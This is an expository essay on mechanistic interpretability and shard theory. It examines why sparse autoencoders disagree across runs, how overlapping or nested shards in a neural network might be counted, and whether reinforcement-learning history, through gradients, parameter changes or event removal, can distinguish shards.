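A difference in level of detail might explain why dictionaries of different sizes disagree, but it can't explain disagreement between dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They paired items across the two dictionaries so that the matches were as close as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

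With dictionaries of 32,768 items for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the two runs shared 42% of their items. With dictionaries of about 131,000 items for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, they shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched items only slowly. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's items still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched items had clear meanings, so they weren't noise. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a training objective with many local optima (solutions that small adjustments can't improve). They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

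The amount of agreement depends heavily on the kind of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of items were shared, using smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders, which penalize total activity. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active items and discard the rest.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which items reappear across runs. About 52% of the items reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable group, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Word fragments appeared far more often in the explanations of unstable items than in those of stable items.

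The stable items also contributed much more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable items are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable items still barely affected either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group almost disappeared, although automatically written explanations of its items could still score well. Agreement between runs thus reflected something GPT-2 had learned, and was a better sign of that learning than a plausible explanation.

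The unstable items lay mostly in a region of the activation space that was similar from run to run, but each autoencoder divided that region along different directions. This is the same mixing of pieces, confined to part of the space. To test whether such a region could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions, with 80 spread freely through a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. In the plane, an item reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, though the runs recovered the plane itself reasonably well.

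### One true decomposition

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the aim of much of this research with Plato's image of carving nature at its joints. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this image assumes too much, and that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes there is "One True Decomposition" for the dictionary to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without assuming that one decomposition is the true one. A neuron firing is a single activity at one level and a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels at the next level down. No level is more real than the others, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. Williams and colleagues therefore propose judging decompositions by how well they support understanding,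 prediction and intervention.

This is a good reply to the worry raised by the base64 example, since a broad item and the three that replace it can all be correct. But a privileged decomposition can contain nested parts, so someone could accept the whole biological comparison and still believe that such a decomposition exists.

The comparison also doesn't cover every kind of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues held the level and purpose fixed and still found conflicting explanations. Two autoencoders with the same size, data and objective also have the same purpose. In these cases, a pluralist has to say either that the rival descriptions are equally good or that researchers need a better test. The biological examples don't show which answer is right.

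Defenders of a privileged decomposition can reply that the disagreement comes from flawed tools. Two bad thermometers may disagree even though the room has a single temperature. The artificial data in Gerasimov and colleagues' study support this reply most clearly, because the 20 directions in the plane were built into the data and the autoencoders still disagreed about them. A different analysis of the errors partly recovered the original directions, so the data contained some information about them that the autoencoders had failed to extract.

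Autoencoders also leave out much of what a network does. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that replacing a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made its predictions much worse. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the result performed like a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. If so, two dictionaries that disagree may both be poor descriptions of the network. Newer autoencoders may do better.

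The most optimistic case for privileged parts is that they are the neurons themselves. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In the image model InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In his view, the network's own neurons are the right parts to study, and an autoencoder replaces them with an unnecessary approximation.

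*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a related Goodfire study of language models that activate only some of their blocks for each token. According to the summary, discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the models' prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons fired for a single reason in a single kind of context. The blogger adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this holds for models with unpublished architectures. Bushnaq had also warned that a small-looking rise in prediction error can correspond to a large loss of ability. If the findings hold up, they would remove one source of disagreement, since everyone can agree on a list of neurons, but they wouldn't determine how to group those neurons into larger units.

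Blaming the tools becomes less convincing if every new tool finds different parts from different starting points. People who blame the tools need a method that finds the same parts each time and also predicts what happens when someone intervenes on them. Agreement alone is not enough, because researchers can get it by changing the objective. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, a ReLU autoencoder had almost no unstable items, but it captured about 83% of the variation in the activations, against 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active items. Parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, is the main attempt to do better.

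Two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from complete decomposition. Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components. It now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months and research on how models think at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the worry that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. These reasons concern urgency, and they leave open whether a correct decomposition exists but would take too long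 to find. Even so, by working at several levels of abstraction, the team is already doing roughly what Williams and colleagues recommend.

### From features and circuits to shards

These studies concern features and circuits, and none looked for shards. Most of the networks they examined had learned to predict text, classify images or compute logical functions from correct answers. An agent that learns from reward might be easier or harder to divide into parts.

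Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to shards with the fewest extra assumptions. Suppose someone describes an agent as having a juice-shard and a friend-shard that each add to its logits. This description is a small algorithm with two intermediate values. The evidence for it might be that, under some map between the network and the algorithm, interchange interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. But if any map is allowed, a network that uses all the same machinery for juice and friends would also pass this test. A shard theorist therefore has to say in advance how a shard may be encoded.

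Applying the XOR result to shards requires assuming that only the circuit and its gates can distinguish the rival explanations. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard conflicts with this assumption because it also refers to the reinforcement events that produced the computations. Two labellings that fit the finished network equally well might fit its training history unequally. Méloux and colleagues did not test whether training history can distinguish between such labellings.

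Applying the autoencoder results to shards requires an assumption about how features make up shards. If a larger dictionary splits a juice item into apple juice and orange juice, and both make the agent grab the juice, the number of features has changed but the number of shards may not have. Instability would matter more if the items for juice and toys lay in a region that every autoencoder divided differently, because the border between the two shards would then run through that region. In GPT-2, removing the unstable items made little difference to the model's predictions, which suggests that most of its output does not depend on borders of that kind. An agent's decisions might depend on them more if it had learned about juice and toys together.

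## How should overlapping, nested and shared computations be counted?

Even researchers who agreed on a network's basic parts could disagree about how many shards those parts make up, because computations aren't always separate. One can be nested in another, as the grabbing subshard is in the juice-shard. Two can overlap, as they would if the juice-shard and a friendship-shard both used the circuitry that moves the baby's arm. Many can share one large resource, such as a world model, the agent's internal picture of its surroundings and of what its actions would lead to.

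### Shards made of shards

In an appendix to "The shard theory of human values", Pope and Turner describe a "family shard" as only an abstraction over varied subshards, which need not steer towards the same future. A parent's urge to stay at home with a young child and the urge to take a better-paid job abroad might both belong to the family shard, although they favour opposite plans. On this view, "the family shard" is a collective name for the subshards, so adding it to a complete list of them would count the same computations twice.

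But the juice-shard is a collection too, and its subshard for grabbing a visible pouch might divide again into one for pouches on the left and one for pouches on the right. If collections are mere abstractions, the real units are whatever can't be divided further, which may be single neurons. If they aren't, the family shard may be as real as any other. Suppose the juice-shard contains the grabbing subshard, one for turning towards a remembered pouch and one for asking a parent. Counting only the juice-shard gives one shard, counting only its subshards gives three, and counting both levels gives four. The same choice arises for the several channels that respond to cheese in Turner's maze-solving network.

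The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the word "just" in the claim that shards are just collections of subshards. He thought a more useful theory would describe subagents built up from simple rules and smaller subagents, with more goal-directed subagents at higher levels, as Marvin Minsky had proposed in *Society of Mind*. In Ngo's example, ordinary moral concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, combine into a utilitarian subagent that judges actions by their consequences. Turner replied that his version of the shard view was very much about how smaller shards build up intelligence. He also agreed with another reader that the theory had a large gap between simple reflexes and shards that negotiate like rational agents.

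The two examples involve different kinds of nesting. A utilitarian outlook can rank two charities that none of the person's earlier concerns covered. The whole does something its members don't do separately, which is a reason to count it as well as them. The family shard gives no such reason if its members only share a subject.

### One world model or many

Pope and Turner also wrote that shards have no private world models. Turner had wanted to avoid suggesting that a mind contains a crowd of little people. In a later comment, he guessed that even the most advanced shards would be unable to consult a world model in relative isolation from the other shards, but he added that he knew little about how advanced shards would work.

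If he is right, much of the machinery behind juice-seeking is not specific to the juice-shard. Every shard uses the same world model, which represents pouches, parents and rooms. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a version in which the shard itself contributes by favouring plans that the world model predicts will lead to certain states.

One commenter doubted that the world model is a single shared thing, citing a hypothesis from the neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy. They proposed that people choose between an apple and a chocolate bar by retrieving memories, such as how each tasted and how they felt afterwards. In their account, these memories sit in physically separate networks and have to take turns, because they reach the neurons that accumulate evidence for a decision through a limited number of "pipes". On this view, the baby's memory that licking juice tastes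 sweet is a miniature world model, and it is also a shard or an important part of one. The memory of adults teaching the child to say "thank you" is another, and it contains nothing about the taste of juice. Most of the supposedly shared world model would then be split among the shards, and they would share mainly the pipes and the accumulating neurons. The disagreement is about how brains and networks are built, so evidence could settle it.

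Pope left a similar question open on AXRP. Shards can affect which plans come to mind and how someone judges those plans, and Filan asked whether a single shard can do both. Pope replied that there might be specialised shards for each job, or different versions of one underlying shard, and that he had no basis for preferring either framework. Changing representations inside the network could still answer part of the question. If proposing and judging plans both rely on one learned representation of juice, changing that representation will affect both. If each has its own copy, it is possible to change one without changing the other.

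### Loosely coupled, perceptual or all one circuit

The discussion so far has assumed that a network contains separable computations. Beren Millidge treats this as an empirical claim. In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, he takes shard theory to predict that training produces loosely coupled subnetworks, each of which carries out a behaviour that earned reward in the past. The subnetworks active in a given situation would compete to determine the action. Counting them would be fairly easy, since each would depend much more on its own parts than on the others.

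Training might instead produce a network that compares its situation with past rewarded ones, settles on an abstract action such as "eat lollipop", and only then translates that into muscle movements. Millidge suggests that such a network might have "perceptual shards", which supply different interpretations of the situation, but no shards organised around behaviours. A researcher who looked only at the last stage might find a single influence on the logits, because the network would already have settled on an action. The circuits could also be so tightly coupled that nobody could meaningfully separate them, and each reward would adjust the whole network. Millidge calls this the "one-big-circuit" perspective.

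Millidge found mixed evidence on whether networks contain one big circuit or many independent ones. In InceptionV1, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and features in higher layers tend to depend on many features below them. This looks more like one big circuit, although some branches of the network specialise. In transformers, researchers had isolated more independent circuits, such as one that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. He knew of almost no studies of reasonably large networks trained by reward.

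On AXRP, Pope gave another reason to expect separability. Swapping two adjacent middle layers of a transformer usually does little damage, and he suggested that this is because the network combines the outputs of many nearly independent pathways. This fits loose coupling, but it is weak evidence for shards, because nearly independent pathways could all be doing the same task instead of specialising in different ones.

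Millidge speculates that two shards with separate circuits could come to help activate each other through the early parts of those circuits, until they are active together and perhaps merge. This would probably be gradual. Juice might activate the friendship-shard occasionally at first and almost always later, with no particular step at which two shards became one. Even then, the juice-shard could still favour grabbing and the friendship-shard greeting. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a different kind of union, in which the shards of a reflective agent reach a bargain and the agent then acts as though it had a single goal. The shards' circuits could remain separate after such a bargain.

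### Five parts and three counts

A small example shows how the count can vary when nobody disputes the wiring. A network has five parts:

1. a juice detector
2. a friend detector
3. an object locator, which works out where a detected thing is
4. a movement planner
5. a greeting routine

Juice-seeking uses parts 1, 3 and 4. Friendly behaviour uses parts 2, 3, 4 and 5.

If a shard is any set of parts connected directly or through other parts, the network has one shard, because the locator and the planner link everything. If shards can overlap, it has two, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. If we set aside the parts that both behaviours use, it has two small shards, {1} and {2, 5}, plus a common resource, {3, 4}.

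Brains provide some precedent for treating a shared resource as separate from the units that use it. Neuroscientists think that in the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions each handle one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each region also gathers the information that determines the strength of its signal to the striatum, which selects the strongest signal. The striatum is shared by all the behaviours rather than specific to one. A reader of Millidge's piece imagined a similar arrangement for shards, in which the more reflexive ones affect the output directly and others compete for control of one optimisation module.

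A possible compromise is to merge two shards only if they overlap enough. A standard measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of parts that both shards use by the number that at least one of them uses. Here the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4, so a merging threshold of 0.3 gives one shard and a threshold of 0.5 gives two. The network doesn't determine the threshold, and the overlap depends partly on how researchers list the parts and which measure they use. If they list the greeting routine as three parts (a wave, a smile and a word) instead of one, the overlap falls to 2/7, or about 0.29, and the shards stay separate even at the lower threshold. Another reasonable measure divides the number of shared parts by the number of parts in the smaller shard. This gives 2/3 in the original example, so the shards merge at either threshold.

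Merging also creates a logical problem. If we add a sixth part, a routine for saying "thank you", we can define a politeness-shard, {2, 5, 6}. Its overlap with the friendship-shard is 0.4 and its overlap with the juice-shard is zero. At a threshold of 0.3, juice is the same shard as friendship, and friendship is the same shard as politeness, but juice is not the same shard as politeness. This is a contradiction, because two things identical to a third must be identical to each other. Merging all three avoids the contradiction, but it puts juice and politeness in one shard although they have no parts in common.

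### Overlap between what?

According to *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), conclusions about the overlap between two circuits depend on whether researchers compare attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text) or the bundles of connections between components. These conclusions also depend on whether a circuit includes only enough of the network to preserve its predictions or also the surrounding structure that reads, writes and routes information.

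The five-part network behaves the same way. Suppose the juice detector feeds the locator, the locator feeds the planner, and the friend detector feeds both the locator and the greeting routine. Juice-seeking uses two connections and friendly behaviour uses three, but they share only the one from the locator to the planner. That is one of four distinct connections, so the overlap is 1/4. At a threshold of 0.3, a researcher will merge the shards if they compare parts but not if they compare connections.

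Computations that use the same neurons may not overlap much. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two that have no computational requirements in common. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They divided up the activations, ablated one division at a time, and scored how much each ablation impaired its own task while sparing the other.

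Some of the networks used tanh units, whose output levels off at both extremes, and most of these units contributed to both tasks. Assigning each unit to one task produced a score of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues rotated the activations before dividing them, the score rose to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. The tasks shared most of their units but were partly separable along other directions in activation space.

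This is good evidence that overlapping neurons don't imply overlapping computations. It doesn't tell us how to count shards, because the researchers chose the two tasks in advance and trained the map to give each its own set of directions. It also doesn't show what would happen to a planner that both tasks needed, because these tasks didn't share such a need.

### Four forms an answer can take

An account of which parts belong to which shard can be a partition, an overlapping cover, a hierarchy or a graded membership.

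| Form | The five parts | Number of shards |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | {1}, {2, 5} and a common resource {3, 4}; or all five together | 2 or 1 |
| Overlapping cover | {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5} | 2 |
| Hierarchy | The whole agent, with {1}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} as branches | Depends on the level |
| Graded membership | 1 fully in juice; 2 and 5 fully in friendship; 3 and 4 partly in each | 2, if both are listed in advance |

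A partition puts every part in exactly one group, which keeps the bookkeeping simple but prevents shards from sharing parts. If the locator and planner are set aside, the juice-shard can detect juice but needs parts outside itself to get any. A partition also needs a group for parts that belong to no shard. By the definition in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, these include any computation that credit assignment strengthened only because it happened to precede a reward.

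A network can also be partitioned in many ways. One of the theory's developers pointed out that a three-layer transformer can be described as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to one another, and that training is identical either way. The same is true of any other division of the parameters into non-overlapping sets.

An overlapping cover keeps each shard whole, so the juice-shard includes everything it needs to get juice. But the shards are then no longer independent. Their sizes add up to seven, although there are only five parts. Deleting every part of the juice-shard would also remove the planner, so the agent could no longer approach its friends unless the network had a backup.

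Subshards fit naturally into a hierarchy, and so do Ngo's levels of increasingly goal-directed subagents. A hierarchy has no single count, since each level has its own. Overlap is also a problem, because every item in an ordinary tree has one parent, so the planner can't sit under both juice and friendship. It needs either its own branch, as in the table, or two parents, which brings back the complications of an overlapping cover.

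Graded membership lets the planner belong partly to each shard, but it requires a definition of what the degrees measure. If they measure use, and an agent meets juice three times as often as friends, then its planner belongs 75% to the juice shard. Moving the agent to a household where it meets friends more often would change the percentage without changing the network. Assigning degrees also requires already having a list of shards.

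The same developer proposed a way to derive shards from a graded picture. On this view, a network has a continuous distribution of possible internal agents with different values, and shards are the "dense regions" of that distribution. But the number of dense regions depends on how far the density must fall between two peaks for them to count as separate, so this proposal still requires a threshold.

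All four forms can describe the same network accurately, but they suit different purposes. To stop the agent from seeking juice without making it unfriendly, a researcher needs to remove only the detector and leave the planner intact. Transplanting juice-seeking into a network that has no locator or planner requires the larger set, because the detector would be useless there on its own.

### Vague or unreal?

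Despite this, shards may still exist and not be just a way of talking about a network's parts. Mountains exist even though nobody can say to the nearest metre where one ends, and two neighbouring mountains with a deep valley between them are clearly two.

Vagueness causes a puzzle about counting that Peter Unger called the problem of the many. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equally good claim to be the cloud, and it seems there must be either many clouds or none. David Lewis replied that the candidates overlap almost completely, and that we can reasonably count almost identical things as one. His reply would work for a circuit of 10,000 neurons of which 20 are doubtful, because any two candidates would share at least 99.8% of their combined neurons. It is less helpful for the juice-shard in the five-part network, where the candidates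 {1} and {1, 3, 4} share only 1/3 of their combined parts, so most of the shard is in dispute.

The number of shards may be definite even if their boundaries aren't. Many philosophers treat a vague statement as definitely true if it is true under every reasonable way of drawing the boundaries. Here the count is two whether shards are allowed to overlap or their common parts are set aside, and it is one only under the rule that joins all connected parts. That rule is generally a poor choice, because most parts of a neural network are connected through others, so it would count almost any agent as having a single shard. But if a network is one big circuit, then one is the right answer, or perhaps the network has no shards.

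One big circuit is therefore a more serious threat to shards than vague boundaries, and measurements can help to tell the two apart. If two shards have a vague boundary, most parts should clearly belong to one or the other, with few in between. Saha and colleagues found roughly this pattern in networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLUs. About 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks, and dividing the network by units gave a score of 0.59. In the tanh networks, only 30% specialised, and there was no clear gap between the two groups. The rotation showed that the tasks were still partly separable in the tanh networks, although the results for individual units might have suggested one big circuit. A researcher would have to search for a gap among directions as well as neurons before deciding that an agent has no separate shards.

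## Can reinforcement history tell shards apart?

Under Pope and Turner's definition, two computations belong to the same shard if similar reinforcement events produced them. This criterion is attractive because researchers can't choose afterwards which rewards an agent received, whereas they do choose how many items a dictionary holds and how much overlap justifies a merger. They still have to work out which events produced a computation and which events count as similar.

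### What one reward changes

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms refine a basic rule called the policy-gradient update, which changes the weights after an event by

Δθ = η · A · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a that the agent took in situation s. The gradient, ∇θ log π(a | s), gives the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The advantage A is positive if the outcome was better than a baseline and negative if it was worse. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes language-model training in which the advantage compares the reward for one answer with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

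Suppose an agent reaches for juice while a friend is in the room, and that it was equally likely to keep playing. A juice unit and a friend unit, both with activity 1, feed the logits for the two actions. For each unit's connection to the reaching logit, the gradient is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If η is 0.1 and A is 2, the update adds 0.1 to each unit's connection to reaching and subtracts 0.1 from each unit's connection to playing. One sip of juice has therefore changed the friend unit's weights as much as the juice unit's, although the friend had nothing to do with the juice. Later events can correct this, for example if the agent reaches when only the friend is there and gets nothing.

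In a deeper network, the gradient also runs back through the earlier layers, so the event changes the parts that located the juice and planned the movement. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights) and found that about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient at each training step. A step pools many answers, so a single answer may affect fewer parameters, but the changes don't stay inside one circuit.

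Conversely, many events change the same circuit. For example, a movement planner used for seeking both juice and friends changes whenever the agent successfully approaches either. Since both rewards, sugar and smiles, shaped the planner, the history criterion puts it in both shards, unless the rewards are similar enough to make a single shard.

The update has no term for the kind of reward. Sugar and smiles affect it only through the number A, so two updates with the same A differ because the situation, the action or the network was different. An observer can still sort events by the kind of reward, but the resulting groups may be far too broad. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded their models only for success at the task, so this sorting would put everything a model learned from thousands of mathematics problems into one shard.

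### How similar is similar enough?

Sorting events by the updates they caused avoids this difficulty. Updates are usually compared by cosine similarity, which Paulo and Belrose also used to match dictionary items. Suppose a network has two weights, and three events cause the updates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosine is 0.8 for the first and second updates, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third. If we link every pair whose cosine exceeds some threshold and call each linked group a shard, the number of shards depends on the threshold.

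| Threshold | Groups of events | Shards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 |
| 0.7 | {1, 2}, {3} | 2 |
| 0.5 | {1, 2, 3} | 1 |

At the lowest threshold, event 2 links events 1 and 3, much as friendship linked juice and politeness when we merged overlapping shards. We could require every pair within a group to pass the threshold, but then event 2 could join either event 1 or event 3, and we would need another rule to place it.

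The cosines also depend on how the network stores its function. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, but doubles the gradient for each outgoing weight. If the second number in each update belongs to an outgoing weight, the updates become (1, 0), (0.8, 1.2) and (0, 2). The cosine between events 1 and 2 falls to about 0.55, and the cosine between events 2 and 3 rises to about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.7 there are still two shards, but event 2 has moved from the first to the second, even though the agent's behaviour and experiences are the same.

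Even one kind of event produces different updates at different times. When the agent has a 50% probability of reaching for juice, the factor 1 − π(a | s) is 0.5. Once the probability is 98%, the factor is 0.02, so the same reward changes the last layer 25 times less. The direction of the update can change too, because training changes the units that respond to juice. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) therefore treats each occurrence of an event as a separate cause, even if the content is the same. Comparing updates across a long training run could split the juice-shard into an early one and a late one.

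### Drori's proposal

In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Jacob Drori turned Pope and Turner's definition into a procedure. He called his choices somewhat arbitrary and made them to have something he could code.

1. Treat a contextually activated computation as a direction in parameter space, which has one axis for each parameter. Methods of parameter decomposition look for such directions.
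2. Replace "reinforcement events" with the parameter updates that reinforcement learning makes, and count two updates as similar if they fall in the same cluster.
3. Allow an update to belong to several clusters.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on the updates. Each dictionary vector is a shard, and its cluster consists of the updates in which it is active.

This handles mixed events better than linking pairs does. A dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the update (0.8, 0.6) as 0.8 of one plus 0.6 of the other, so event 2 contributes to both shards. But a dictionary with three items could represent each update with a single item of its own. The number of shards therefore depends on the chosen dictionary size, as it previously depended on the threshold. The autoencoder would probably also show the instability that Paulo and Belrose found between training runs.

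Drori was more concerned about three practical obstacles. The first is storage. By Miahi and Belilovsky's figures, one full-precision update for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 30 gigabytes, so 10,000 updates would need about 300 terabytes. The second is the size of the autoencoder, since a dictionary of only 1,000 items would contain 7 trillion numbers. The third is that a sum of about 100 items, which is typical for autoencoders trained on activations, might not reproduce an update well.

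Drori suggested studying only a small subset of the parameters, or training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning and keeping only the most recent updates. Another method, L3D, shrinks the autoencoder by writing its large tables as products of smaller ones. Drori thought the third obstacle might not arise, because *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had found that reinforcement learning changes few parameters. This is weaker support than it seems, because a thousand updates could all change the same small set of parameters and still point in a thousand unrelated directions.

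Nobody seems to have published an attempt at Drori's experiment. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) comes closest, but it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers without any reward. Rosser took a Google model with 4 billion parameters, in which only an add-on of 2.2 million parameters was trainable, and computed a gradient for each of 5,000 examples. The method compressed each gradient to a manageable 6,800 numbers. It also rescaled the gradients according to how strongly each direction affects the model's error, which should make them depend less on how a network stores its function. It then learned a dictionary of 500 "atoms" from them.

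Some atoms were easy to recognize. The five whose examples had the most similar gradients were for short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. But only 43 of the 500 atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.1 between the gradients of their top examples, and Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. Grammar correction had three separate atoms, and writing code had five. The result also depended on the penalty for using many atoms. With a penalty ten times smaller, a typical atom covered about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples instead of about 100, and with a penalty ten times larger, there were no usable atoms.

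Adding an atom to the model's weights or subtracting it often changed behaviour a great deal. One atom could raise the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, or lower it to zero, though its cosine score was only 0.103. The yes/no atom scored 0.647 but raised its associated behaviour by only 12 percentage points. A tighter cluster of updates therefore does not necessarily give more control over what a model does.

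The atoms also grouped examples by type of response rather than by topic. If updates from reward behaved the same way, reaching for juice and reaching for a toy might fall in one cluster, and asking a parent for juice in another. That would split the juice-shard Pope and Turner describe between two clusters.

Clustering by gradient is older than Drori's proposal. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn indivisible skills, which they called quanta. To look for them, they took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions. One cluster contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. They had no way of knowing the right number of clusters beforehand, so they tried many and displayed clusters from a run with 400. They also assumed that each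 prediction uses a single skill, which they thought was probably unrealistic.

These studies give some reason to think gradients contain real groups. Rosser cites a 2025 result by Chen Henry Wu and colleagues in which gradient clustering recovered known groups of examples almost perfectly. But Rosser, like Michaud and colleagues, calculated gradients at one setting of the weights. Such gradients show how each example would change the model at that point, which may differ from how it did change the model during training.

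### The marks that reward leaves

If different rewards changed different parameters, researchers could infer a network's reward history from which parameters changed. Mukherjee and colleagues' results looked promising. They compared 10 language models before and after training with seven algorithms that they classed as reinforcement learning, and found that only about 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. These parameters were spread over nearly all the layers. Within a layer, the matrix of changes was almost always close to full rank, meaning that it didn't reduce to a few repeated patterns. When they trained a model twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the parameters that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

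Later work explained much of this sparsity by the way computers store numbers. Language models commonly use a format called bfloat16, which rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's size. For a parameter of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step in Miahi and Belilovsky's training was about 0.000003, so such a parameter would need roughly 26 steps in the same direction before its stored bfloat16 value changed. They found that about 99% of parameters looked unchanged in this format after each step, even though nearly all had non-zero gradients. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which the small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also attributes the sparsity to the conversion between formats. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format throughout, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

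Rounding doesn't explain why separate runs change the same parameters. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models that started from the same weights but learned from different data with different algorithms. In one block of layers, the sets of changed parameters had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Rotating parts of the starting model without altering its function removed this overlap. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the starting model influences where the visible changes occur, largely regardless of the data or algorithm. A map of changed parameters is therefore better evidence about the model before reinforcement learning than about which rewards it received.

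The direction of the weight change may be more informative than its location. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. But unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so we can't infer much from this result about what the models learned.

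Some events leave a parameter with no net change. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' training runs, 20% of the parameters ended up different, 72% never visibly changed, and about 8% received updates that cancelled out. (Another passage in the paper gives 8.5% of the parameters that ever changed, which would be only about 2% of the total.) Because of rounding, the 72% probably includes many parameters that did change slightly, but updates can cancel out in any number format. If juice raises a weight by 0.2 and a later disappointment lowers it by 0.2, the weight ends up the same as if neither event had happened.

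### Removing an event

The marks in the weights are only indirect evidence that an event produced a computation. A more direct test is to retrain the agent without the event and see what it learns.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, studied a simulated car whose policy was a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. They logged every training update, removed those that involved a hazard such as leaving the road, and replayed the rest. The original car reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but after they removed the hazard updates from the last stage of training, it never did. They also examined 47 decisions where the original car and a failing version would have chosen differently. For 46 of them, removing a small group of events, or just their penalties, made the original car choose the failing version's action. In about half the cases,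 a single event was enough.

One of these decisions, to brake and steer left at a junction, depended on an event in which the car had gone straight on and left the road. Deleting the whole event reversed the decision. Deleting only the penalty did not reverse it, but reduced the margin in its favour from 6.14 to 0.48. The penalty therefore accounted for most but not all of the event's effect, and someone who attributes a shard to "reinforcement events" has to decide whether to include the rest of the event.

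The table made this unusually easy because each update changed one entry, and removing other events at random never altered the decision. In a neural network, each update changes weights that many decisions share, so removing one event can slightly affect many of them.

Removal can also mean two different things. We could delete the baby's first sip of juice but keep all its later experiences as they were, in which case little may change, because hundreds of other sips reinforced the same behaviour. Or we could delete the sip and let the baby live on from that moment, in which case it may never reach for juice again and never develop a juice-shard. Rege proved that, for learners whose behaviour affects what they experience next, replaying fixed records cannot in general determine the effect of the second kind of removal. In one of his examples, the same event is helpful when measured by one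 kind of removal and harmful when measured by the other.

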